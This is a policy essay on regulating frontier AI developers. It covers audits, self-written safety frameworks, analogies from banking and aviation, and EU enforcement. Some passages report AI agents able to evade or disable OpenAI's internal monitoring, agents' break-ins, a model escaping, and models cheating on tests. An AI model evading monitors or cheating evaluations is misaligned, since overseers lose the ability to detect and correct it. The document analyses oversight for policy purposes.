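NASA employs experienced pilots and air traffic controllers to read its aviation safety reports. California sends AI incident reports to an office that mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. New York's law funds staff to read reports by requiring large developers to share the cost of running the state's new office, while California's SB 53 has no such levy.

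Outside experts could help interpret incidents if they could see the reports, but both states exempt the reports from public-records laws. Legislators had a good reason, since a detailed account of how a model escaped could help someone repeat it. The emergency office will instead give the legislature and the governor anonymised, aggregated information once a year from 2027, and New York's office will publish its first such report in 2028. A researcher who could have explained a particular incident would learn little about it from these annual reports.

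## Third-party auditors

An auditor can read records that disclosure laws keep from other outsiders, and can employ specialists that a state emergency office lacks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of a frontier developer as outside experts checking the company's claims about safety and security, and judging its systems and practices against relevant standards. To do this, the experts need deep access to non-public information.

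Private auditors amplify a regulator's capacity. Suppose a regulator has enough specialists to examine four models a year. If private firms examine 20 and the regulator repeats a random fifth of their work, the same staff can supervise all 20 examinations. The firms can also specialise, some in biology and others in computer security, which a small agency can't do.

Auditors can multiply mistakes as well as extend a regulator's capacity. If they all run the same weak test, or write what their clients want to read, the regulator receives 20 wrong reports instead of four right ones. A public body therefore has to decide who may audit, inspect the auditors' work and remove those who do it badly. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does this in American finance. Congress created it in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies.

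### From scope to consequence

The first step in an audit is deciding what it will cover. An auditor can examine a model to find out what it can do, for example whether it can break into a hospital network. An auditor can also check whether a company's staff followed its procedures, such as getting the required approval before a release, or compare the company's public claims with its internal records. An auditor who checks only the public claims could confirm that a developer's report on a harmless chatbot is accurate without learning that the developer keeps the weights of a far more capable internal model on a badly protected server.

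Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies. An audit of the public product can miss an internal tool with wider permissions. It can also go out of date when engineers relax a filter or connect the model to a new tool, even if the model stays the same. Components that are safe separately can be dangerous together, as when an agent splits a harmful task into requests that each look innocent.

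The auditor and the company then agree on access. The auditor may only be able to send prompts, or may also see weights, logs, records of computing use and minutes of meetings, and interview staff. The company may insist that auditors work on its premises to protect its secrets. The auditor also has to protect its test questions, because a company that saw them could train its next model on them. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can.

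Auditors can gather evidence by repeating some of the company's own tests, comparing its release checklist with the record of who decided what, and looking for computing use that doesn't match any declared project. They also have to confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use.

The auditors should state in their finding what they examined, how confident they are and what they could not rule out. The company can correct factual errors in a draft, but the auditors decide the conclusions. The full report then goes to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator, while the public gets a summary that the auditors certify as fair.

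An audit can only detect problems, so someone else has to impose any consequences. A regulator can fine a company or order a repair. If the law doesn't require audits, business customers and insurers could apply pressure by refusing to deal with unaudited companies, as The Decoder notes.

### Illinois's annual audit

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of large frontier developers. Developers must be audited every year starting on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after they first count as large if that is later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the requirement as a move from asking companies to document their risk management to asking them to show that it works, and compares it to the audits under the EU's Digital Services Act.

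Lawyers have described the audit's scope differently. Levi and colleagues write that it covers the act's obligations, but DLA Piper (2026) says it covers only the section on frontier AI frameworks, the state's term for safety frameworks. The Illinois General Assembly's bill text, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, supports the narrower reading. That section also covers reports on new models, summaries of risks from internal use and misleading statements. The duty to report incidents is in another section, so an auditor would check whether a company followed its own procedure for identifying incidents but would not have to check whether it reported them to the state.

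The developer also writes the framework, so an audit could find perfect compliance with a weak one. Such an audit would be useful for showing that the company keeps its commitments, but it would not show that they are adequate.

Under the same text, the developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but the payment can't depend on the result and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor still has a reason to keep the developer satisfied, because the developer may hire it again the next year. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, but can restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises.

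The report must describe any material departures from the rules, assess the company's internal controls and carry the lead auditor's signature. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. If officials ask for the report, the developer may still redact it. So the auditor may learn a great deal that the state does not, and by the general form of Ashby's law, the state can't fit its response to the redacted information. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

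The audit clause does not provide for a public body to accredit auditors or inspect their work. Auditors must show "demonstrated competence" and follow generally accepted auditing standards, but according to Brundage and colleagues, nobody has yet agreed on detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. Two firms could apply quite different tests and both claim to meet the requirement.

### Four levels of assurance

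The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a nonprofit think tank co-founded by Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage writes that it aims to make audits "effective and universal". The Decoder reports that AVERI raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies.

AVERI's main proposal, which Brundage developed with co-authors from dozens of organisations, is a scale that tells readers how much an audit could have missed:

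| Level | Typical length | What auditors can examine | What could still escape them | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks | Several versions of one system, with some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Samples of logs, decision records, staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
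| 3 | Several years | All models, including their weights, and any process or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | The same, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought levels 3 and 4 might become feasible during 2027 if investment began quickly, but they were uncertain about both.

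The higher levels address what Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) call the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen sold cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during the tests. At levels 1 and 2, auditors mostly assume that a company may be careless but is not deceiving them. This assumption is reasonable for finding sloppy work but not for checking whether a developer has secretly trained a forbidden model.

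Finding enough people who can do level-3 audits will be harder than paying for them. At $5 million each, audits of five developers would cost $25 million a year, roughly half of the EU AI Office's funding, and the developers could pay.

### Private regulators that compete

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that government set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. Unlike an auditor, which checks a company against somebody else's rules, a private regulator would also design the rules and make its clients follow them.

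This arrangement could provide variety quickly. Private regulators can pay market salaries, and one that invented a better way to detect dangerous behaviour could sell it to many clients. The government would supervise the licensed regulators and leave the details of each model to them.

However, developers may prefer a lenient regulator to an inventive one. Hadfield and Clark expect government to prevent this by withdrawing the licence of any regulator that fails to achieve the required outcomes. That could work for common harms such as car accidents, where officials can compare accident rates, but it works poorly for rare catastrophes. Suppose one regulator's clients together have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and another's have a 0.1 percent chance. The first group has about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, and the second about 99 percent.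 If neither group caused one in that time, officials would have almost no evidence of which was ten times as dangerous.

A 2025 California bill, SB 813, adapted the idea. The version Senator Jerry McNerney introduced would have had the attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. Similar proposals elsewhere call the private bodies independent verification organisations.

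Legal protection gives developers a reason to seek certification voluntarily, but it makes a lenient certifier more harmful. An undeserved certificate would mislead the public and weaken the lawsuits that might have exposed the mistake. A legislature that offers protection should at least remove it when a developer withheld relevant facts from its certifier.

### Who picks and pays the auditor

The strongest evidence on auditor independence comes from industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. Factories there already had to hire private auditors, who measured pollution in three seasons each year and sent the readings to the regulator.

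The existing system had sensible safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300 at the time), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost around 40,000 rupees. At the lower price, some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

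The experiment covered 473 plants, about half of which entered a new system at random. It changed four things for them:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
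4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched these back-checks more closely earned more.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible and attracted little attention. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied. Better incentives therefore changed the behaviour of existing firms, without any need to find more honest ones.

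Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants reduced their emissions. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of it. Capping the top 1 percent of readings reduced the estimated fall to 0.11 standard deviations.

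The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests the pay had an effect of its own. Random assignment without back-checks might have achieved much less, since a plant could still have bribed its assigned auditor.

### Five clients instead of 473

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other industries, but the conflict of interest they found applies directly to AI, because under the Illinois law the client also chooses and pays the auditor. Some remedies would transfer more easily than others.

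Paying auditors from a central pool would transfer best to AI. Illinois can already charge large developers proportional fees to cover the cost of running the act, and legislators could let the agency pay auditors from similar fees. A developer could not then reward a lenient auditor or underpay a thorough one.

Random assignment would be harder, because it needs several qualified auditors to choose from. Rules in other industries sometimes treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees. An auditor whose only clients were five developers paying equal fees would get 20 percent from each. Many people with the necessary skills own shares in a frontier developer, and Brundage and colleagues would exclude them from leading that developer's audit. Assigned auditors would also know one developer's secrets when they audited its rivals. Still, choosing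 at random between even two qualified teams would prevent a company from picking the more lenient one.

Back-checks also depend on the number of audits. Suppose a regulator repeats a random fifth of all audits. If an auditor falsifies 15 audits, the regulator has a 96 percent chance of repeating at least one of them, but if it falsifies two, the chance is only 36 percent. To reach 96 percent in the second case, the regulator would have to repeat about 81 percent of audits, which would eliminate most of the saving in staff. It is better to check part of every audit. An audit of a frontier developer might contain 100 findings, and repeating 20 of them would catch widespread falsification even if the regulator had only one audit to inspect.

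A back-check also requires something that two teams can measure in the same way. In Gujarat, the legal limit for one common water pollutant was 30 milligrams per litre, and the auditors and the colleges that checked their work used the same equipment. Two honest AI auditors could disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, and punishing disagreement would teach auditors to copy one another. Regulators should therefore tie pay and penalties to findings that others can reproduce, such as test scores and log entries, and judge other findings by the quality of the reasoning.

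A regulator would also have to be willing to act on honest reports. Gujarat's regulator could order a plant's water and electricity cut off. In Illinois, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company the state counts as a large developer, so honest auditors might have less effect there.

### Three weeks inside OpenAI

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a review of how OpenAI watches its internal agents for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions its staff did not intend. One person from METR and one from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research carried out the review from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Their access was deep enough that they could read OpenAI's internal code, its documentation and the instructions given to its monitoring model, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

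*Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the reviewers worked on site with an escort, using OpenAI devices that could not leave the premises. They wrote a 61-page internal report, and OpenAI redacted some details from the public account. The reviewers found that the system did not cover all of the agents' activity and that agents could in principle evade or disable parts of it. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they have not evaluated this claim.

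Although the exercise lasted only three weeks, it went deeper than a level-1 audit normally would. But it was a voluntary pilot, so the monitoring had no legal standard to meet and no public body could demand a second visit. An accredited audit would ideally include a second visit so that the auditor could check a company's claim to have fixed a fault.

It also shows how few people do this work. David Rein of METR, one of the two reviewers, had spent three weeks on a similar exercise at Anthropic earlier that year, according to METR (2026). Even if legislators require annual audits of every large developer by 2028, they can't create experienced auditors by then.

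Auditors also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. Suppose an employee tells an auditor about a weakness in the company's monitoring, and the company then fires the employee for mishandling sensitive information. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the company was protecting its secrets or punishing the employee for being frank.

A company has a legitimate interest in controlling the release of sensitive information, but an auditor learns little if employees fear losing their jobs for answering frankly. A written agreement could reduce this conflict by specifying who may speak to the auditor, what they may discuss and which channel they should use. It could also give an outside arbitrator the power to settle disputes quickly. The Illinois audit clause guarantees access to materials but has no provision for interviews, so companies and their auditors have to resolve this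 problem themselves.

### Systems that change after the audit

Even a thorough and honest audit goes out of date. Janssen objects to relying only on periodic audits to oversee AI agents, because the agents keep producing new behaviour after an audit ends. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly argue that intermittent oversight does not give regulators the tools to watch agents and intervene when necessary.

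How quickly an audit finding goes out of date depends on what the auditor examined. Suppose a finding about a model's settings has a 5 percent chance of becoming false each week and stays false until the next check. With annual checks, it is true on average 36 percent of the time. With checks every four weeks, it is true 93 percent of the time. A finding about who can stop a release might have only a 0.2 percent chance of becoming false each week, so it would be true 95 percent of the time with annual checks.

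Brundage and colleagues therefore propose timing each check according to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine management and safety culture once or twice a year, review again after a new release or a serious incident, and use automated tools to monitor the settings of systems in use. They would list the conditions on which each finding depends, and the finding would lapse if any of those conditions changed. For example, an auditor might certify a model only for as long as a particular filter stayed in place.

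Somebody still has to notice the change and decide that it matters. There is no consensus yet on how large an increase in a model's abilities should trigger a new audit. If the company decides, it can split a large change into small ones that each fall below the trigger. An auditor with direct access to the logs could add up the small changes.

A periodic audit can also examine the company's own continuous monitoring. The reviewers at OpenAI asked whether the system that follows the agents could fail, rather than try to follow every agent themselves, which would have been infeasible. This reduces the mismatch in variety, because a monitoring system changes more slowly than the behaviour it monitors. But OpenAI was already altering the system on 21 July, the date as of which the review covered it, and METR published the findings three months later.

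Under continuous audits, auditors who work inside a company for years may come to see it as their employer. Gujarat limited each audit firm to three consecutive years at a plant, whereas AVERI's level 3 relies on a lead auditor who stays for several years and learns the company's systems. Because so few teams are qualified, replacing them often would lose much of that knowledge. A regulator could instead replace the lead auditor every few years and leave the automated tools and their records in place for the next one.

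## Making developers write and run their own safety rules

The EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 both rely on safety frameworks that developers write for themselves. Each developer has to follow its framework and be able to show that it did, while officials oversee the process. But an auditor who checks a developer against its own framework can only be as demanding as that framework.

Making developers write and run their own safety rules lets the regulator rely on the firm's variety. If a developer's staff can recognise many kinds of danger and respond suitably to each, the regulator doesn't need the same abilities and mainly needs to know whether their system works. But the staff may not be pursuing the public's goal. A developer that wants an early release can use the same skill to protect its launch date rather than to prevent catastrophes.

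### Where the idea comes from

Requiring firms to write and follow their own rules is a form of meta-regulation. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out an influential version, "enforced self-regulation", in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). As Scott describes it, firms must set their own rules and report them to an agency, which monitors and enforces them. Ayres and Braithwaite would have governments try voluntary self-regulation first, move to enforced self-regulation if that fails, and keep detailed commands in reserve. In their scheme, the agency also approves the firm's rules. Neither the EU code nor SB 53 makes a developer wait for official approval of its framework, so a weak framework can be in use before any official objects.

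Cary Coglianese and David Lazer explained when such rules make sense in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). A regulator can tell firms which technology to use, set a result they must achieve, or require them to plan for the danger themselves. Prescribing technology works when firms are alike, and setting results works when officials can measure them. When neither condition holds, they recommend required planning, which they call management-based regulation. Frontier AI fits because models change too fast for a fixed list of safeguards and catastrophes are too rare to use as a measure of safety. But a regulator that can't measure results will also find it hard to tell whether the planning helped.

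### Inside a safety framework

The main parts of a framework are much the same under both laws:

| Part | EU code | California's SB 53 | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named risks | Four fixed risks, plus any others that a structured search finds | Catastrophic risks, as the statute defines them | Which further risks to include |
| Capability levels | Measurable tiers, at least one of them not yet reached | Thresholds for dangerous abilities | Where each level lies |
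| Tests | Light tests during development, full assessment before release | An account of how the developer assesses models and uses outside testers | Which tests to run, and what triggers them |
| Safeguards | "Appropriate", and robust against attempts to defeat them | An account of the safeguards and how the developer judges them | How strong they must be |
| Decision rights | No release unless the risk is acceptable | An account of how assessments affect release and extensive internal use | What counts as acceptable, and who decides |
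| Revision | Review at least every 12 months | Review at least once a year | Whether to tighten or loosen the rules |

The four fixed risks in the EU code are loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each, a developer has to write scenarios of how the harm could happen and divide the danger into tiers. For cyberattacks, one tier might begin when a model can exploit known flaws with a person's help, and the next when it can break into a well-defended network alone.

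*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also requires the developer to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. This estimate may be the most useful part of the framework for a slow regulator. An official who learns in January that a developer expects to reach the next cyber tier in September has eight months to find someone who can test for it.

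Light tests, which can be automated, take place at points the developer chooses, such as after a certain amount of training or when the model gains a new tool. The full assessment comes before release. The developer then reports the results to the AI Office, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If a model cheated in 10 percent of its runs, five samples would have only a 41 percent chance of including a case, compared with 96 percent for 30 samples. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but its staff must first think to do so.

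When the developer judges whether a risk is acceptable, it has to add a safety margin to allow for tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do, improvements made after testing, and people who get round the safeguards. If the risk is too high, the developer must not proceed. It has to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. The developer also names the kinds of attacker its computer security should keep out. A model weaker than one anybody can already download is exempt from the security measures, since a thief would gain little from it.

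The text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page also suggests how to divide responsibility within the company. A board committee oversees the system, and executives such as the head of research manage the risks their work creates. Another executive with no research or product development duties monitors them, and someone who reports to the board is responsible for internal audit. A company that follows this pattern as far as suits its risks can presume it meets the code's requirement for clear responsibilities. The separation is sensible, but everyone in these roles still works for a company that wants to release models.

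Every review must assess whether the framework is adequate for the developer's current models and those it expects over the next 12 months. It must also assess whether the developer has followed the framework, including any breaches and the reasons for them. Serious incidents or near misses that suggest an unacceptable risk bring the review forward. The AI Office gets unredacted access to the framework and every update within five business days of the company's final approval.

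SB 53 requires large developers to address most of the same topics, as well as the risks of using models internally. But it mainly requires them to describe their approach and then follow it. It doesn't require a safety margin, and it has no general rule against releasing a dangerous model. A Californian developer whose framework allowed a risky release would break the framework rules only if it departed from that framework.

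### Limits that the developer sets

As Kwon and Casper noted, the EU code lets companies define their own risk tiers and criteria. Suppose one developer starts its cyber risk tier at 20 percent success on a set of hacking tasks and another starts it at 60 percent. A model that succeeds 40 percent of the time would trigger extra safeguards at the first company and none at the second. Both have to justify their threshold, so the AI Office could tell the second company that its reasons are poor.

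The code's glossary gives the industry further influence by defining "best practice" as what providers of the most advanced models accept as the best methods. If every leading developer neglects the same test, none departs from best practice under that definition. In many places, though, the code requires companies to go beyond best practice to the "state of the art". Officials can also still object to a company that follows the code, because following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act.

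A company can also sign only part of the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Most developers of the most advanced models have signed, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

Published safety frameworks leave a lot out. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent. Nearly all the frameworks lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk and a capability level at which the company would pause development. These limits would let an outsider say that a developer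 had gone too far.

Developers have also loosened their commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* letting it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change, and to check first that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to stop training more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that stopping on its own would do little good while its competitors continued.

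That argument may be correct for a single company, but it also shows why voluntary rules tend to weaken in a race. Each developer can cite the others to justify loosening its own rules, even if all of them are acting in good faith. Under SB 53, a developer must publish any material change to its framework and explain its reasons, but it may still make the change. The EU code gives officials more grounds to challenge a change, because the revised framework must still keep risks acceptable and match the state of the art.

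Even a rule that stays the same can be hard to enforce if the developer wrote it. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for a model with high cyber ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. Because OpenAI had written the framework, it was also the best authority on what the wording was meant to say. A regulator that approved frameworks in advance, as Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, could have asked about the ambiguity before a release depended on it.

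### Banks that measured their own risk

Bank regulators tried a similar approach on a large scale. Under the simple Basel rules of 1988, a bank needed as much capital for a loan to a safe company as for a loan to a shaky one. From 2007, Basel II let banks use their own models to estimate each borrower's probability of default, and a higher estimate meant the bank needed more capital. Supervisors had to approve each model, and banks had to show they had used it internally for at least three years.

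Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the result in Germany. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 chose to use their own models, and these banks held about half of the loans. They moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models. Two banks could therefore lend to the same company and both estimate its chance of defaulting within a year, but only one bank's estimate might determine its capital requirement, because the other's loan had not yet moved to the new system.

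For the same company in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 percent lower. The errors were largest for the loans that looked safest, where a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital. Banks reported an average default probability of 0.06 percent for that group, but 0.53 percent of the loans defaulted. For every €100 of unsecured lending in this group, a bank needed €1.90 of capital, but would have needed €6.10 at the actual default rate. Behn and colleagues estimate that using actual default rates across all the loans under the new system would have raised the capital requirement for unsecured lending by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent.

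The banks seem to have known that some of their estimates understated the risk of default. They charged higher interest on those loans, and interest rates predicted defaults better than the estimates did. Banks with little spare capital gave lower risk estimates for the same company than well-capitalised banks did. In the version of the system that let banks estimate more quantities themselves, capital requirements were lower even though losses were higher.

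Part of this may have a more innocent explanation. If several banks assess a company, the one with the most optimistic estimate will probably offer the best terms and win the business, so banks tend to end up with loans whose risk they have underestimated. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened, but the interest rates make it unlikely to be the full explanation. They do not accuse the banks of fraud. They leave open whether the reform did more harm than good, because the banks that adopted it increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to the others.

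Supervisors were involved throughout and still missed the problem. They had hundreds of models to check and examined them one at a time, so each check had too little data to prove a bias. They also couldn't see the interest rates. The underestimates came mainly with new loans, rather than as a sudden, easily noticed drop in the estimates for existing loans when a portfolio moved to the new system.

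Later reforms limited the banks' discretion. The final Basel III package sets a minimum for the default probabilities that banks estimate and limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its total capital requirement. In 2017, the European Central Bank also began a review of banks' models, with more than 200 on-site examinations and around 100 staff. An AI regulator could copy the minimum by fixing a few capability levels at which every developer must apply certain safeguards, regardless of its own framework. Haldane and Madouros made a similar case for keeping a simple rule alongside a complicated one.

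### Boeing's employees as inspectors

The FAA, which regulates American aviation, went further and delegated part of the inspection too. For decades it had let selected people in the industry do certification work on its behalf. In 2005 it reorganised the system and gave manufacturers such as Boeing more authority over that work. Boeing pays the people who do this work at the company, but they are supposed to represent the FAA.

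The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft's new flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the two sensors that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Its guidance dealt poorly with new technology in an existing type of aircraft, and its engineers struggled to combine their own certification work with overseeing Boeing's. The FAA was still short of engineering resources when the OIG reported in 2021, almost two years after the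 second crash, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021).

Boeing already had some of the missing information. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* found that employees acting for the FAA raised important issues within the company but did not keep the FAA adequately informed. According to Business Jet Traveler, one of them raised concerns internally in 2016 that never reached the FAA and did not lead to adequate design changes. In Ashby's terms, these employees detected problems, but their signals went to the firm instead of the regulator.

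The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, describe the FAA as a case of regulatory capture. In an internal FAA survey, 54 percent of respondents in the aircraft certification service said the service did not delegate appropriately, and 56 percent thought outside influence on the agency was affecting safety.

The FAA also had little success punishing Boeing. By 2015 it was pursuing 13 enforcement investigations, many of them about known problems that Boeing had failed to correct. It settled them all for $12 million, with up to $24 million more if Boeing broke the agreement. Boeing's gross profits over roughly the period of the violations exceeded $80 billion, so the initial payment was about 0.015 percent of them. By June 2019 Boeing had reportedly missed some of its obligations, and the FAA had not imposed the additional penalties.

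### Why some delegation works

Delegation sometimes works. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) studied American states that required factories to plan how to reduce their use or release of toxic chemicals. These factories cut their releases more than factories elsewhere, even though they generally did not have to carry out their plans. The effect lasted about six years. Aviation had an excellent safety record during the decades when the FAA delegated some of its work. Even the German banks that underestimated risk did not show the same downward bias on loans whose capital requirements did not depend on the banks' estimates.

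The contrast within the German banks is the most informative, because the same institutions were doing the same kind of work. They had the skill to judge risk, but the accuracy of their reports varied with how much those reports would cost them. A regulator should therefore worry most about delegated judgments that can delay a release or require expensive safeguards, and about developers that a delay would hurt most. Boeing suspended 737 MAX test flights on its own initiative in May 2017, when a supplier reported possibly defective engine parts. But it was delivering aircraft again within a week, so the episode is weak evidence of what a company will do when caution is expensive.

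Regulators need a measure that the firm did not produce to check its work. Researchers could expose the banks' bias because loans default often enough to compare with the estimates, and the American factories had to report their toxic releases publicly. AI catastrophes are too rare for a similar comparison, but regulators could use substitutes. The AI Office will receive developers' forecasts of when their models will reach the next risk tier, and can compare them with what happens. If a developer's models keep reaching tiers earlier than forecast, or its tests keep missing abilities that outsiders find within days, it has a poor method or a reason to underestimate risk. Officials could also ask several developers to assess the same openly available model, much as different German banks assessed the same borrower. If one developer consistently rated it as less dangerous than the others did,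 officials could examine that developer's assessments first.

The penalty has to be large enough to affect a developer's decision about whether to comply. Suppose following its own framework would delay a developer's release by a month and cost it $100 million, and officials would discover a breach half the time. The fine would then have to exceed $200 million before compliance became cheaper. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum of 3 percent of turnover exceeds $200 million for any developer with a yearly turnover above about $6.7 billion. Lawsuits and lost customers add to the cost of a breach, but only if somebody discovers it.

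Scott doubts that self-regulation always needs a credible threat. Industry self-regulation in Japan has often had much less state power behind it, and it may still be effective. But frontier developers compete across several countries and have already cited one another's behaviour as a reason to relax their rules, so shared norms seem a weak substitute for penalties in their case.

Delegation therefore reduces the number of judgments a regulator has to make but not the skill it needs to make them. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter recommended that the AI Office have a safety unit of 100 people. A year later, the unit was just over a third of that size. The experts also wanted a separate team to follow frontier developments, because staff with urgent deadlines had no time to do so and nobody was assigned to it.

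## Enforcement powers and the range of possible responses

When a developer breaks its own safety rules, somebody outside the company has to respond in a way that suits the breach. A fine that would ruin a start-up, for example, hardly affects a very large company. A regulator that sees a danger clearly but has only one or two usable responses still has little variety in Ashby's sense.

### What the European Commission can do

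The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that the EU AI Office alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Developers therefore deal with the Commission, which the Office belongs to, instead of 27 national authorities. In the text of the Act on the European Commission's website, *Article 91* covers requests for information, *Article 92* evaluations, *Article 93* corrective measures and *Article 101* fines. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds the procedure. Roughly from mildest to strongest, the responses are:

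| Response | When the Commission can use it | How long it takes | Used by late November 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal compliance dialogue | Whenever officials have questions | No set length | Yes, since 2025 |
| Request for documents or information | To judge whether a developer complies | Officials set the deadline | Yes, since August |
| Evaluation, with access to the model | If the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | The Office consults the member states' AI Board, and the Commission sets a deadline for access | Apparently not |
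| Binding commitments | If a developer offers to reduce a systemic risk | As long as the dialogue lasts | Apparently not |
| Corrective order | If a developer neglects certain duties, or an evaluation raises serious concern | No set length | Apparently not |
| Fine | After an intentional or negligent breach | At least 21 days for the developer's reply, then a decision and perhaps a court case | Apparently not |
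| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | "Where necessary and appropriate" | No set length | Apparently not |

The last column relies partly on an open letter sent to EU leaders in November. According to Uuk, the signatories urged the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations, market removal and fines, which suggests that it had not yet taken those steps. The Commission had, however, moved from informal contact to formal requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the two companies had volunteered documents about their agents' break-ins, which the Office judged insufficient.

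To evaluate a model, the Commission can demand its source code, its weights and access to the computers that host it, up to everything the developer's own employees can use. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what officials are testing. A developer that refuses access faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks the safety rules, so it can't limit its losses by withholding evidence. Article 101 sets no lower maximum for refusals, although Christoph gives one.

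One clause of Article 93 lets the Commission order a developer to meet the duties that apply to all general-purpose models, but it does not cover the extra duties for models with systemic risk. To order safeguards against a systemic risk, the Commission first needs an evaluation that raises serious and substantiated concern. A shortage of testers therefore limits what the Commission can do as well as what it knows. The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall has no such condition, so on paper the Commission can issue its most drastic orders more easily than an order for safeguards.

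Withdrawal and recall are also poorly suited to some dangers. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was internal, so taking it off the market would have changed nothing. An order to isolate the test environment would have been a much better response.

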